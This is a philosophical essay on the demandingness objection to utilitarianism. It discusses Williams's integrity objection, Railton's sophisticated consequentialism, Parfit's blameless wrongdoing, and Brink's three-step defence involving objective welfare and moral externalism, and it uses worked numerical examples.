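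Critics often reply that there is a moral difference between acting and letting things happen. Williams agrees, but thinks the distinction too unclear to settle cases as hard as these. He relies instead on the difference between my projects and someone else's. If Jim refuses and Pedro kills the twenty, the killing results from Jim's refusal in the weak sense that it would not otherwise have happened. But Jim does not make Pedro shoot. The villagers die because of what the soldiers have set out to do, and the captain would be lying if he told Jim "you leave me with no alternative".

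On this view, utilitarianism lets other people's projects determine what an agent must do. In the figures above, 50 of the units in favour of the job come from the rival's enthusiasm for weapons research. If the rival were as reluctant as George, those units would disappear and George ought to refuse, by a margin of 10, even though his own convictions would be the same. Sobel would point out that a consequentialist already denies that it matters whose projects lead to a death. This is true, but Williams openly rejects consequentialism on this point and does not base his objection on the size of anyone's loss.

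### From commitments to integrity

Williams calls a person's most serious projects commitments. People can be committed to a person, a cause, an institution, a career or even the pursuit of danger. Elsewhere he uses the term "ground projects" for the commitments that give a life its point. His argument can be set out in six steps:

1. A utilitarian's general aim is to bring about the best outcomes, but that aim would be empty unless people also wanted other things.
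2. Some of those other things are commitments. They may make people happy, but people do not pursue them as a means to happiness.
3. A utilitarian theory that ignored commitments would recognise only selfish desires and general benevolence, so a plausible version has to count them.
4. A utilitarian agent must nevertheless treat his own commitments as one source of satisfaction among many, and act against them whenever the total requires it.
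5. The total depends on what everyone else is trying to do, so other people's projects can require him to act against the convictions on which he has built his life.
6. If he complies, his actions no longer come from those convictions, and he becomes a channel between everyone's projects and the best outcome.

Williams concludes that the requirement is "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Williams explains integrity here as wholeness, an agent's ability to act on his own purposes and not merely carry out other people's. Integrity in this sense has little to do with honesty.

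Step 6 is the most doubtful. George cares about his children and presumably wants fewer of these weapons in the world, so if he took the job for those reasons, he would be acting from concerns of his own. A convinced utilitarian may also be as deeply committed to doing the most good as George is to opposing weapons, in which case utilitarianism does not separate her from her convictions. Even if she has few other projects, she could still pursue that aim by helping other people with theirs. Williams's argument is more convincing about people who have other deep commitments, which is nearly everyone, and he presents it as a point about extreme cases.

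### Wrong and not merely costly

George's case shows that the objection is not simply about large sacrifices. He would think it just as wrong to develop the weapons at ten times the salary, so his complaint is not about a sacrifice that higher pay could make up for. Financially, refusing is the expensive choice, and his wife and children bear much of the expense. The donor could agree that giving away 59,400 dollars would be admirable and still say that nobody should require it of her, whereas George does not think that taking the job would be admirable.

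Jim's case supports the same conclusion. A critic worried only about the burden on the agent would have to weigh Jim's anguish against nineteen lives, and few people would say that enduring it was too much to ask. Williams considers the extent of a person's "apparently boundless obligation" to improve the world a real question, but sets it aside because it does not bear directly on these cases. The two complaints can still overlap. When someone has built her life around a project, giving it up may be both a betrayal of her convictions and a terrible loss.

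### Readings of the objection

Scheffler thinks the objection arises from a mismatch between the personal point of view and consequentialism, which gives people's concerns moral weight only in proportion to what they add to the best overall outcome. He rejects a simpler reading, on which a theory undermines integrity whenever it might require someone to give up a project. Almost any moral theory would require this in bad enough circumstances, so only complete egoism would avoid the objection. His remedy is a prerogative that permits agents not to bring about the best outcome when doing so would require too great a sacrifice from them.

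In *The Meaning of Integrity*, a master's thesis at McMaster University, Marshall (2025) objects that Scheffler has turned Williams's point into a complaint about burdens. The job is hard to see as a burden on George in the relevant sense, given what he and his family would gain. A prerogative also seems the wrong kind of remedy, because it would permit George either to refuse the job or to accept it, and he believes that accepting would be wrong. Scheffler's diagnosis fits George better than his remedy does, since George's opposition to the weapons matters to him in a way that the impartial sum leaves out.

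Sophie Grace Chappell reads the objection as depending on the internal reasons thesis, which Williams defended in a later paper. According to this thesis, a person has a reason to do something only if he could conclude that he should do it by deliberating soundly from motives he already has. In Williams's example, a man wants gin and is about to drink petrol that he mistakes for gin. He has a reason not to drink it, because he would not want to if he knew what it was. But a bank robber would have no reason to give up robbery if doing so would achieve nothing he cared about.

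On Chappell's reading, as Marshall explains it, a person's reasons come from his projects, and he could never pursue those projects if he always acted impartially, so he has no reason to always act impartially. Chappell doubts that the internal reasons thesis can support this conclusion, and therefore doubts the integrity objection. George's case adds to the difficulty, because he could reason soundly from his love for his children to the conclusion that he should take the job. The thesis therefore cannot by itself explain why he should refuse.

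On Marshall's more modest reading, impartial morality may give George reasons, but it has no authority to make him ignore the reasons his commitments give him. Marshall understands a commitment as a judgement about what matters ethically, which a person cannot set aside as she might a taste. Someone who feels like schnitzel can happily order carbonara instead. But if a vegetarian orders the schnitzel because she has already avoided meat all day, Marshall thinks she was never committed to animal welfare.

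Other considerations can still outweigh a commitment. Marshall takes an example from Williams's 1965 essay "Ethical Consistency", in which Agamemnon sacrifices his daughter so that his fleet can sail to Troy. Agamemnon may never think he chose wrongly, but acting against his duty to his daughter does not cancel it, and he will feel that he failed her. Likewise, Jim could be right to shoot and right not to find the decision easy.

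The objection can apply even when a moral theory and a commitment favour the same act. In another of Williams's examples, a man can save either his wife or a stranger from a disaster. Williams says that if the man has to reason that she is his wife *and* that morality permits people to save their wives in such situations, he has had "one thought too many". Marshall concludes that the objection is about how people deliberate, and so applies to any theory that tells them to deliberate impartially.

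This reading explains Jim's case well, but not all of Williams's view about George. If commitments only supply reasons that an agent must take seriously, George could take his seriously and still accept the job, yet Williams says this would be the wrong answer. A utilitarian can also reply that a theory of what makes acts right need not guide deliberation, and Brink's defence relies on this reply. *Williams's integrity objection as a psychological problem* (2023) offers another reading, on which people who accept utilitarianism are psychologically unable to be committed to their projects. That claim is easier to test than the others, and a utilitarian who was plainly devoted to her friends or her work would count against it.

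### Vicious commitments

Philosophers disagree about whether people whose deepest commitments are vicious can have integrity. Miller's encyclopedia entry *Integrity* contrasts accounts based on consistency or identity with others that include moral requirements. Integrity in Williams's sense seems open to anyone with settled convictions. Suppose George's rival has built his life around developing nerve gas but could do more good by giving it up. If he stopped because utilitarianism required it, he would be as cut off from his convictions as George would be in the laboratory, but hardly anyone would think the requirement was mistaken.

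So the fact that a requirement separates someone from his convictions does not show that the requirement is wrong. Williams can accept this, since he says that considerations of integrity do not by themselves solve practical dilemmas. But he then needs another explanation of why George should refuse, and the obvious one is that George is right to object to the weapons. Marshall restricts commitments to ethical judgements, but this does not remove the problem, because he describes the majority's hatred in Williams's example of the prejudiced society as expressing a commitment about how to treat the minority.

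### The charge of self-indulgence

A utilitarian may say that if Jim refuses, he is being squeamish and failing to save nineteen people in order to keep his own hands clean. Williams admits that this charge is unsettling. His first answer is that it assumes what it is meant to prove. The utilitarian asks Jim to regard his horror at killing as an unpleasant experience, which would be trivial beside so many deaths. Jim, however, regards it as a sign that the killing would be wrong, and calling him squeamish does not settle whether he is right.

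In *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, Williams explains when the charge of self-indulgence would be fair. A generous person thinks about what somebody needs, while a self-indulgent person thinks about his own generosity and enjoys the thought that he is expressing it. Similarly, a man might act out of love for Isolde or out of concern for his image of himself as a great Tristan. Utilitarians can be self-indulgent too. A man who abandons a dependant for the sake of the general welfare may care less about the people he helps than about being a person who helps them.

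Williams denies that integrity is a case of this fault, although someone who acts for the sake of his own integrity seems to be thinking about himself. He argues that integrity is neither a motive nor a virtue. People have integrity when they act from the motives that are most deeply theirs, and those motives are about things other than integrity. When someone says that an evil will not come about through him, we cannot tell from his words why he is refusing. He may be afraid of being tainted, but he may also be horrified by what he has been asked to do.

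This is a good answer to an accusation about motives, since it shows that George could refuse the job without thinking about his own purity. It does much less to justify a refusal by Jim, because the villagers will die whatever his motives. Williams accepts that if Jim refused, the relatives of the dead could truthfully tell him that he could have prevented the deaths. He also notes that George's wife has some reason to care about her husband's integrity, whereas the villagers, "quite properly, have no interest in Jim's". A defender of Jim's refusal would have to offer the villagers more than his clear conscience as a justification.

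### Integrity and other people's needs

The replies so far accept that integrity conflicts with the demands of utilitarianism. Ashford (2000), in *Utilitarianism, Integrity, and Partiality*, questions whether integrity protects people from heavy demands at all. She argues that, in the current state of the world, a valuable kind of integrity commits people to extremely demanding obligations. She thinks this follows on any plausible account of their obligations, including Williams's own.

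Affluent, the mother who paid for music lessons instead of giving more to charity, illustrates the idea that integrity depends on responding to other people's needs. She loves her children, but she presumably also thinks of herself as a decent person who would not let a stranger die for the sake of something minor. If she can keep believing this only by not thinking about what her money could do, her life is less whole than it seems. Someone who took strangers' needs seriously from the start might have to give up a great deal, but the requirement would not alienate her, because she would be acting on her own commitments.

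How much Affluent would have to give depends on what her concern for strangers commits her to. *Consequentialism, integrity and demandingness* uses Ashford's argument as a test case and resists the conclusion that morality is highly demanding, denying that it follows from the analogy between rescuing a particular person in immediate danger and helping humanity in general. The same step was in dispute in Singer's pond case. If Affluent is committed only to rescuing people she comes across, she can buy the lessons and keep her integrity.

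Even if Ashford is right about people like Affluent, George can keep his objection, because his commitment is already based on concern for the weapons' future victims. He and the older chemist may agree completely about how much those victims matter, but they disagree about whether the prospect of slowing the research could make it right for George to take part in it.

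## Brink's defence: the method of decision and the theory of welfare

Williams's remark about "one thought too many" is a complaint about how people deliberate, and utilitarians have long denied that their theory tells people how to deliberate. Brink begins his 1986 defence of utilitarianism with this denial, which he argues lets utilitarians justify people's special concern for themselves and those close to them. He then turns to welfare, arguing that if self-determination benefits people far more than pleasure does, utilitarianism protects their projects better than its critics suppose.

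Brink calls the first of these steps a partial rebuttal of the objection, and he thinks a worry about impartiality remains after both. But he has good reason to want the demands to be lower. In *Objective Utilitarianism* (1989), the chapter of his book that returns to the subject, he counts a moral belief's coherence with people's considered moral beliefs as evidence that it is true. If most people still think, after careful reflection, that Affluent may buy the music lessons, that is evidence against a theory that forbids it.

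### Standards and methods

A standard of rightness (Brink's "criterion of rightness") states what makes acts right or wrong, whether or not anyone thinks about it when acting. A decision method (his "decision procedure") is the way of deliberating that a person actually uses. Act utilitarianism is only a standard of rightness. It ranks acts by total welfare but does not specify what an agent should think about when choosing.

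Railton illustrates the difference with a tennis player who is so obsessed with winning that he plays badly. A coach advises him to think less about the score and more about the game itself. He does so, comes to love the game for its own sake, and wins more often now that he thinks less about winning. Winning is still his aim and his measure of success, and he would have dropped the new approach if his results had got worse.

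In 1876 F. H. Bradley complained that utilitarianism would condemn people to "an incessant practical casuistry", in which they had to judge every choice by the general good. In *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, Pettit (2024) counters this complaint with Sidgwick's remark that the end which supplies the standard need not always be the end people consciously aim at. He also quotes the legal philosopher John Austin, who wrote that no orthodox utilitarian had ever expected a lover to kiss his mistress for the sake of the common good.

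Deliberating is an act with effects, so a utilitarian can judge methods of deliberation by their results. Ord (2005), in a thesis on this reply, observes that books on consequentialism usually give it only a small note, although it may imply that a consequentialist should give up calculating altogether. Railton would not go that far, but he describes several situations in which calculating leads to worse results. In an emergency, a person who stops to compare outcomes acts too late. A timid employee who deliberates about asking for a raise will talk himself out of it. Calculating also leads to a regress, because before deliberating you would have to work out how long to deliberate, and before that, how long to spend working that out. The sensible solution is to acquire habits that settle such questions without calculation.

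Railton defends *objective consequentialism*, the view that the right act is the one that would in fact do the most good, however the agent chooses it. He rejects *subjective consequentialism*, the view that people should always try to work out which act would do the most good. To show how far apart the two can be, he imagines a demon who punishes humanity terribly whenever people fail to reason as Kant recommended. An objective consequentialist would then want everyone to become a Kantian, and might even want all memory of consequentialism erased. But she could still hold that consequentialism was true, because its truth would make the conversion right.

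Some philosophers reply that a moral theory must be one that people can always recognise and teach openly without violating it. Railton answers that this begs the question, because it exempts the act of teaching a moral theory from being judged by its consequences, though he admits that the issue deserves fuller discussion. The demon example shows that the distinction is coherent, but a theory that people were better off not believing would be a strange guide to life.

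Silverstein (1994), reviewing the book in which Brink restated his defence, makes a different objection. Brink holds that a person can accept a moral claim without having any motive or reason to act on it. Silverstein argues that, on this view, accepting utilitarianism is only believing that certain acts have the property of being right, so it makes no sense to ask whether anyone should use the theory to decide what to do. This does not seem to follow, because someone who already wants to act rightly can sensibly ask whether she would succeed more often by thinking about total welfare, just as the tennis player can ask whether he would win more often by thinking about the score. Silverstein's objection may count against Brink's account of moral judgement, but the distinction does not depend on that account.

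### How partial people can do more good

Sidgwick gave one reason to take special care of your family, which is that you know best what they need. Suppose John has a free evening. If he spends it on his wife, Anne, he has a 90 per cent chance of doing something she needs, which would be worth 10 units of welfare to her. If he spends it on a stranger with an equal need, his chance is only 30 per cent. The expected benefit is 9 units for Anne and 3 for the stranger, so John can expect to do three times as much good by helping Anne. If everyone is in roughly this position, people who look after their own families will together do more good than people who divide their evenings among strangers.

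In this example, John's knowledge of Anne justifies helping her first only if the stranger's need is less than three times hers. If the stranger's need were worth 40 units, John's less effective help would be worth 12 on average, and he ought to leave Anne to manage by herself for the evening. Local knowledge therefore supports partiality only among people whose needs are similar, which is why it gave so little support to partiality in the case of the donor with 60,000 dollars.

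Railton's character John gives this argument. When a friend praises his devotion to Anne, John explains that people should help where they are especially well placed to do so, and that he knows better than anyone what she wants. He adds that he is fond of her, so helping her is no great burden. Everything he says may be true, but Anne might well be hurt to hear it. She may have hoped that he looked after her at least partly for her own sake, but he describes her as the person he happens to be able to help most effectively.

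Railton pairs John with Helen, who supported her friend Lisa through a depression. When Lisa thanks her, Helen replies that Lisa deserved it after all Lisa had done for her, and that friends have agreed to stick together. Helen reasons about duties and reciprocity rather than maximisation, yet her answer is almost as chilly as John's. So a utilitarian can say that the trouble comes from bringing any general principle into a friendship in this way.

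A second reason for partiality is that some valuable things disappear when people pursue them for the sake of total welfare. A close marriage is good for both partners, but they can't have one if they constantly check whether spending an evening together is the best use of their time. Juan, the other husband Railton describes, is devoted to his wife, Linda, and says that he loves her and that doing things for her is almost part of him. He mentions the wider world only when a friend presses him about all the needier people he could help. He then says that the world is a better place when people can have relationships like his, and that those who try to save it by themselves tend to burn out.

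Juan is what Railton calls a *sophisticated consequentialist*, someone who has a standing commitment to living the life that does the most good but is not committed to any particular way of making decisions. He usually acts out of love, without thinking of the general good, but his motives satisfy a counterfactual condition, in that he would try to live differently if he came to believe that his way of life was morally indefensible. This condition works through his dispositions and habits, so he does not think about it each time Linda needs something, and might not think about it for years.

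Railton argues that love on these terms is still love, because being committed to someone for her own sake is different from putting her above everything else. A man can be devoted to both his wife and his child for their own sakes, though he can't put both first when their interests conflict. Ordinary love is also conditional. People may stop loving a friend who turns out to be cruel, and nobody concludes that they never cared about him. Juan's condition is unusual because it concerns the welfare of strangers, but he hardly ever has reason to think about it, so Linda need not feel that he is constantly reassessing his love for her.

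This answers much of the complaint about deliberation and explains how a utilitarian could endorse feelings that seem incompatible with her theory. It does not yet show that she may keep anything the theory requires her to give up.

### Juan's unplanned trip

Railton tests his view with a case in which love and the general good plainly conflict. Juan and Linda work in different places and normally meet every other week. One week she sounds depressed, so he decides to make an extra trip to see her. The charity Oxfam could use the fare to dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Even after counting Linda's low spirits, Juan's guilt and any harm to the marriage, the well would do more good than the visit. Juan knows this and could stay at home and send the money if he tried, but he still goes.

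Railton concludes that Juan acts wrongly, but that he may be right to have the character that leads him to make the trip. Invented figures can show how both could be true. Suppose Juan faces this choice twice a year, and each time the trip produces 10 units of welfare and the well would produce 60. If he were less devoted to Linda, he would send the money both times, but his marriage would be worse, and he would become more cynical and do less for other people generally.

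| Juan's character | Good from his marriage | Good from his other work and giving | Good from the two fares | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devoted | 100 | 400 | 20 | 520 |
| Less devoted | 60 | 300 | 120 | 480 |

The devoted character is better by 40 units, so Juan should keep it. But each trip is 50 units worse than sending the money. If devoted Juan sent the money both times, the total would be 620, more than either character produces. Railton stipulates that staying at home would not change Juan's character, so nothing in the example prevents him from doing better on each occasion. However, no character available to him would reliably make him devoted all year and cool on exactly those two weekends.

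The standard of right action and the method of decision differ here because people cannot choose a new character for each act. The best character may therefore produce some wrong acts. Some utilitarians have avoided this result by changing the standard, so that an act is right if it comes from the best character or conscience. Railton rejects this change because he thinks even the most useful conscience may sometimes call for an act with worse consequences than another the agent could have performed.

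Many people will find it hard to believe that visiting an unhappy wife is wrong. Railton suggests that they are reacting to the kind of man who would stay at home and write the cheque, since he might be too distant or self-righteous to be appealing. He also says that "not right" means only that the trip was not the best thing Juan could do, and that it may still have had a lot of merit. The suggestion about character is plausible, since people do find it hard to judge an act without imagining who would do it. The remark about meaning is less helpful, because if "wrong" means only "less than the best", act utilitarianism no longer states a duty that Juan has failed to fulfil, and he may fairly ask what he was required to do.

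Pettit offers a different way to narrow the gap. He thinks the consequences of an act should include what a person gives someone simply by acting from a certain attitude. If Juan visits Linda out of love, he gives her love, which is a good in addition to her better mood. Railton's list of effects may have left this good out. But in the example, it would have to be worth another 50 units for the trip to match the well, five times as much as everything else the trip achieves. It could settle closer cases in favour of love, but charitable gifts can also come from real concern for the people who receive them.

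### Wrong but blameless

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit called this combination of a wrong act and a good motive "blameless wrongdoing". His example is Clare, who could either give her child some benefit or give a much greater benefit to a stranger in need. Because she loves her child, she benefits him. Parfit's consequentialist says that Clare acts wrongly, but from a motive it would be wrong for her to lose. If parents stopped loving their children this much, the effects would be far worse than those of acts like Clare's, so she does not deserve blame.

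De Lazari-Radek and Singer's reply about Harriet Tubman depends on the effects of blaming her, whereas the excuse Parfit offers for Clare depends on her motives. Even if blaming Clare did some good, perhaps by encouraging other people to give more, she would still have the excuse that she acted from a love she ought to keep.

Affluent seems to have this excuse too. She buys the music lessons because she loves her children, and nobody wants her to love them less. But the excuse applies only if a mother with the best available character would have bought the lessons. Many loving parents don't, and their children seldom doubt that they are loved. The excuse does not obviously apply to a donor who spends 5,000 dollars on a new kitchen. She may be acting from an ordinary wish for comfort, and to excuse her, a utilitarian would have to show that weakening that wish would make things worse.

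The excuse is also of little use to someone who is still deciding. If Juan asked a utilitarian friend on the Friday night whether to go, she would have to say that going would be wrong, even if she was glad to know a man who would go anyway. Juan could not take the fact that he would be blameless as permission to go. Clare has also failed to do what utilitarianism requires, however good her excuse.

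In *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, Brad Hooker agrees that consequentialists should recommend a decision method dominated by rules, such as rules about promises or about caring for one's children. But he also thinks it can be problematic to recommend the rules and then give them no role in the standard of rightness. In Clare's case, for example, her teachers would have brought her up to put her child first and praised her for doing it, while believing that she often acted wrongly when she did. Hooker's solution is to judge acts by rules.

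Pettit tries to turn blamelessness into something closer to permission. He distinguishes a weak sense of "right", in which the right option is the one that best promotes the good, from a strong sense, in which it is also obligatory. An option that does the most good is obligatory only if people would be willing to blame someone for not taking it. If they would not blame someone because the burden is so great, the option is beyond the call of duty. On this view, which Pettit traces to John Stuart Mill, Clare fails to do what is best but violates no obligation.

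This lowers the demands considerably, but it does so by giving up the claim that people must always do the most good. It also ties obligation to the burdens a society regards as acceptable. In a rich society where hardly anyone gives to charity, people may be unwilling to blame a donor who keeps nearly all of her 60,000, and she would then have no obligation to give more. The recipients would have reason to object to deciding her obligation in this way.

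### The best character for a rich person

The argument so far has assumed that the character that does the most good is affectionate and fairly ordinary. Brink and Railton both need this assumption. In an earlier article, *Brink, Kagan, Utilitarianism and Self-Sacrifice*, Hooker (1991) argues that neither of Brink's steps shows act utilitarianism to be less demanding than its critics claim, and he says that one of his objections applies equally to Railton. He also notes that Brink uses the distinction between standard and method more as Railton does than as earlier utilitarians such as Mill and Sidgwick did.

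Juan's own defence of his marriage shows the weakness of the assumption. He says that nobody could have a relationship like his if *everyone* were always asking who had the greatest need. That may be true, but an act utilitarian assesses Juan's options given how other people actually behave. Most of them will go on loving their families and giving little to charity however he lives. If he became less devoted, the world would lose one good marriage, and what he did with the time and money saved might be worth much more.

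Burn-out is a better argument, since it concerns what would happen to Juan himself. Suppose that the donor, with her present character, gives 10,000 dollars a year. At 5,000 dollars a life, this saves two people a year, or 80 over forty years. With a more single-minded character she would give 30,000 dollars and save six a year. If she lost heart after fourteen years and never gave again, she would still have saved 84 people. Her present character would therefore have better results only if, with the more single-minded one, she burned out within about thirteen years or did a great deal of other harm.

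Some people would collapse sooner than that. Others could develop a character between the two, giving 20,000 a year and keeping enough ordinary pleasures to carry on for life, which would save 160. The psychological facts do support some partiality, but only as much as makes a person more effective, and most well-off people seem to have a good deal more than that. The case also concerns only what character the donor should have, and some acts that come from the best character will still be wrong.

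Railton accepts that objective consequentialism is "a demanding and potentially disruptive morality", even after allowing for psychology and for the difference between wrongness and blame. He thinks the solution is partly political. In a country without organised disaster relief, people everywhere might have to interrupt their lives to help after an earthquake, whereas in a country with a good public system, untrained volunteers would mostly get in the way. So a consequentialist should often work for better institutions instead of trying to rescue people alone. Railton adds that political change takes time, and people must be able to bear their lives in the meantime.

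This is sound advice about how to do good, and it would make morality less disruptive for people living after the institutions are established. For today's donor, it changes the form of the sacrifice. If campaigning for better aid policy would save more lives than giving money, she ought to campaign and to keep giving up evenings and income as long as doing so increases total welfare.

### A different theory of welfare

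Brink's second step, unlike his first, changes what counts as welfare. According to a review of his later book *Perfectionism and the Common Good*, he wrote in 1989 that traditional utilitarians take welfare to be either pleasure or the satisfaction of preferences, and that his own version relies on quite different claims. The review adds that he has since come to prefer the label "perfectionist" to "utilitarian". Silverstein quotes Brink's account as construing welfare "in largely nonsubjective terms".

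On an objective theory of welfare, how much something benefits a person can depend on more than the pleasure it gives her or the desires it satisfies. Hooker classifies Brink's theory as objective because it holds that how much a person gains by realising her capacities does not depend solely on how much she enjoys or wanted to realise them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* cites Brink among philosophers who think that welfare consists of a list of goods, which might include friendship, knowledge, achievement and autonomy as well as pleasure. Such a theory is still utilitarian as long as everything on the list is part of somebody's welfare. Beauty, as Moore values it, does not meet this condition because it need not benefit anyone.

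Railton also favours a list of this kind, partly because of Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that can give people any experiences they like. A person plugged into it could feel exactly as if she were writing a great novel or spending an evening with friends. Most people would not want to spend their lives in the machine, although they could expect to enjoy themselves more there than anywhere else. They seem to care about what they actually do and whom they actually do it with. If they are right, pleasure is not the only thing that makes a life go well.

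The experience machine supports the list but does not show how to weigh the goods on it. Railton proposes giving each good a weight and adding up the results, so that enough of one can make up for a loss of another. Brink makes the stronger suggestion that a utilitarian can treat self-determination, or autonomy, as a dominant good, one that trumps even large amounts of lesser goods such as pleasure. A utilitarian could make this precise either by giving self-determination a very large weight or by ranking it strictly first, so that pleasure matters only when two options are equal in self-determination.

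### Pleasures, projects and aid

Suppose a novelist has spent six years on a book. Finishing it would give her and her few readers 100 units of pleasure. She could instead write for a television quiz that gives each of a million viewers 0.001 units, or 1,000 in all. If pleasure is all that matters, she must abandon the book for the quiz, even though no viewer would notice the difference. Brink's second step removes demands of this kind, which make utilitarianism look absurd.

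If each person who can carry out a project of her own counts for $K$ extra units, the book is worth $100 + K$ and the quiz is still worth 1,000, so the novelist should finish the book if $K$ is greater than 900. With a large but finite $K$, a big enough audience would still outweigh the book. If $K$ is 2,000, for example, that would take a little over two million viewers, whereas under the strict ordering no number of viewers would be enough.

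As a third option, the novelist could take a well-paid job she does not care about and use the money to help ten people who now spend nearly all their time getting food and water. Her help would make it possible for each of them to have projects at all. To keep the comparison simple, suppose this produces only 50 units of pleasure.

| Option | People with a project | Pleasure | Total if $K = 0$ | Total if $K = 2{,}000$ |
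|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the book | 1 | 100 | 100 | 2,100 |
| Write for the quiz | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fund the ten people | 10 | 50 | 50 | 20,050 |

Giving weight to self-determination can keep the quiz from outranking the book, but it doesn't keep aid to the ten people from outranking it. They gain the same kind of good that the novelist loses, so the weight applies to their gains as well as to the novelist's loss. Aid does more good than the book whenever $10K + 50$ is greater than $100 + K$, which is true of any $K$ above about 5.6, and its advantage grows as $K$ increases. Under the strict ordering, ten projects outrank one regardless of pleasure. In this example, no value of $K$ makes finishing the book the best of the three options.

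The point matters because the demandingness objection was always mainly about aid. Donors almost always have to choose between their own plans and the lives of people who are too poor or too ill to have many plans, and whose deaths would end whatever plans they have. Hardly any donor has to weigh her life's work against the faint amusement of a million people.

A dominant good can even make the donor's position worse. Suppose she needs 20,000 dollars a year to pursue her projects, and that people with 600 need another 2,400 each before they have time for anything but survival. Her first 40,000 could bring sixteen people to that point. She would lose only comfort, which is a lesser good and so counts for almost nothing against what they gain. On the logarithmic scale, this loss at least counted for about 1.1 units. The theory also requires her to give 19,400 more, which would end her own projects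 but enable eight more people to pursue theirs.

A defender of Brink might answer that a donor cannot give people self-determination. A donor can provide food, schooling and time, but the recipients have to make lives of their own, and some will not manage it, whereas the novelist is well placed to finish her own book. This reply combines Brink's two steps by applying the point about local knowledge to the good that matters most. If each of the ten has a probability $p$ of coming to live a self-determined life because of her help, the expected number is $10p$, and she should finish the book only if $p$ is below one in ten. The probability may be that low for some kinds of aid, but this is hard to believe of a programme that keeps children alive.

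Self-determination could mean two things, and neither gives the donor's projects more weight than those of the people she could help. If it means deciding for oneself how to live, the donor who chooses to give her money away loses little of it, because giving is her decision and a moral requirement does not force her as a thief would. A theory that values this kind of freedom would have no special objection to her sacrifice. If self-determination means the ability to carry out one's projects, she does lose it by giving, but the people she could have helped lose it if she does not give.

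Even when the second step protects the novelist's project by ranking the book above the quiz, act utilitarianism requires her to finish the book. She would act wrongly if she generously gave it up to entertain the million viewers, yet most people think the choice is hers. The theory of welfare can change which option is best, but the agent must still take the best one, so the theory gives her no prerogative to choose between them.

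On these figures, then, Hooker is right that a better account of welfare does not reduce the demands to anything near what critics would accept. The second step is still useful because it answers the charge that utilitarianism would sacrifice a person's deepest aims to any large enough crowd with trivial desires, which is a real objection to the version based on pleasure. It also presents the conflict in a more serious form, between people who all have lives to lead. Brink can concede that the novelist would still have to give up her book for the ten, since he never claimed to have removed every conflict with the personal point of view. He goes on to deny that the remaining conflict is an objection to utilitarianism as a theory of morality.

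## Brink's conclusion: a doubt about the authority of morality

The novelist may admit that funding the ten people would do far more good than finishing her book, and still ask why she should give up six years of work for them. Brink treats this as a worry about morality itself, about whether it is rational to meet impartial moral demands, or whether they always take priority over a person's other reasons. He claims that the worry supports utilitarianism, whether or not anyone can answer it.

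### The third step

Brink's reasoning seems to run as follows:

1. Even after the first two replies, people doubt that they should meet impartial demands at great cost to themselves.
2. They doubt, more precisely, that they have decisive reason to meet these demands.
3. This doubt makes sense only if morality does make such demands.
4. So people who have the doubt are already treating morality as impartial.
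5. Utilitarianism explains why morality would be impartial in this way.
6. So the doubt supports a utilitarian account of morality.

A person has decisive reason to do something when, all things considered, she lacks sufficient reason to do anything else. *The Division of Normativity and a Defence of Demanding Moral Theories* includes Peter Singer's example of a hiker called Helen, which fits step 2 exactly. Helen accepts that, with so many people in need, morality lets her keep only enough money for her own basic needs. She spends the rest on travel and hiking equipment anyway. She doesn't think her love of mountains morally justifies this, but she doesn't think she is being irrational either.

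Helen has to ask whether to do what morality requires only because she thinks it forbids a trip she wants to take. This makes step 3 attractive.

### Requirements without decisive reasons

Step 2 allows a gap between what morality requires of a person and what she has decisive reason to do. Brink calls the view that allows this gap externalism. A review of *Perfectionism and the Common Good* quotes his 1989 statement that the concept of morality guarantees neither that moral considerations motivate people nor that they give people reasons to act. Whether they do depends on the correct theory of reasons, what morality requires, and facts about people and the world. An externalist may therefore believe that everyone has excellent reasons to be moral, but she cannot establish this just by analysing the concept of morality.

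There are stronger and weaker ways of tying morality to reasons. *Supremacy reorganized* distinguishes three:

- *Authority*: if morality requires an act, the agent has some reason to do it.
- *Permission*: she has sufficient reason to do it, so complying is never irrational.
- *Supremacy*: she has decisive reason to do it, so failing to comply always is.

Supremacy is another name for moral rationalism, and it is the only one of the three that Brink must treat as open to doubt. Helen could accept Permission, since she may think that giving her money away would be just as rational as going hiking. An egoist would reject Permission because he thinks it irrational to make any sacrifice that does not benefit him in return. Both can believe that morality makes impartial demands while doubting that people should always meet them.

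In *Self-Love and Altruism*, Brink (1997) later stressed that such doubts need not lead to scepticism or relativism. Moral requirements could be objective and important even if people could sometimes ignore them without being irrational. He still wanted to see how far the demands of morality and practical reason can be reconciled.

### Sidgwick's dualism

Sidgwick had faced the same gap a century earlier. He found it reasonable for a person to aim at her own greatest happiness, and equally reasonable for her to aim at everyone's. The donor with 60,000 dollars should give nearly all of it away if she aims at the general happiness, but if she aims at her own, she should keep it unless generosity makes her happy enough to make up for the loss. Sidgwick saw that a God who rewarded generosity would remove the conflict, but he did not think ethics could prove that such a God existed.

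Brink calls his two readings of this dualism internalist and externalist. On the internalist reading, a theory of what people should do is also a theory of what they have reason to do, so utilitarianism and egoism are contradictory answers to the same question and at least one must be false. On the externalist reading, utilitarianism is about what the donor morally ought to do and egoism is about what it would be rational for her to do, so both can be correct. Brink finds support for the externalist reading in Sidgwick's moral psychology and views about moral knowledge.

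Sidgwick's own reaction makes this reading harder to accept. The conflict dismayed him, and he described it as a contradiction in what seems reasonable. If he had thought that egoism alone was the correct theory of rational conduct, he would have seen no contradiction, since the rational choice would have been to follow self-interest. But Brink could be wrong about Sidgwick and still have described a coherent position, and his third step depends only on that position, not on whether Sidgwick held it.

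### Doubts about reasons and doubts about requirements

Case (2016), in *Rethinking Demandingness*, offers some support for step 2's claim that the remaining worry is about reasons. He imagines a burdensome law that nobody enforces and everyone considers useless. The law demands a great deal in one sense, but few people would be troubled by it. Case concludes that a demanding morality troubles people because of what it implies about how they have most reason to act. If so, showing Helen that she has good reason to go hiking would remove most of what troubled her, even if hiking remained wrong.

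Susan Wolf's essay "Moral Saints" (1982) also seems to favour Brink, but it is about moral ideals, while the demandingness objection is about moral requirements. Wolf thinks that taking Jane Austen as a role model is as rational and as good as taking Mother Teresa, although Mother Teresa was morally better. She concludes that the moral ideal should stay as high as it is, and that people should stop assuming that a perfectly moral life is the best one to lead. Defenders of supererogation can agree that Mother Teresa was morally better without accusing Austen of doing anything wrong.

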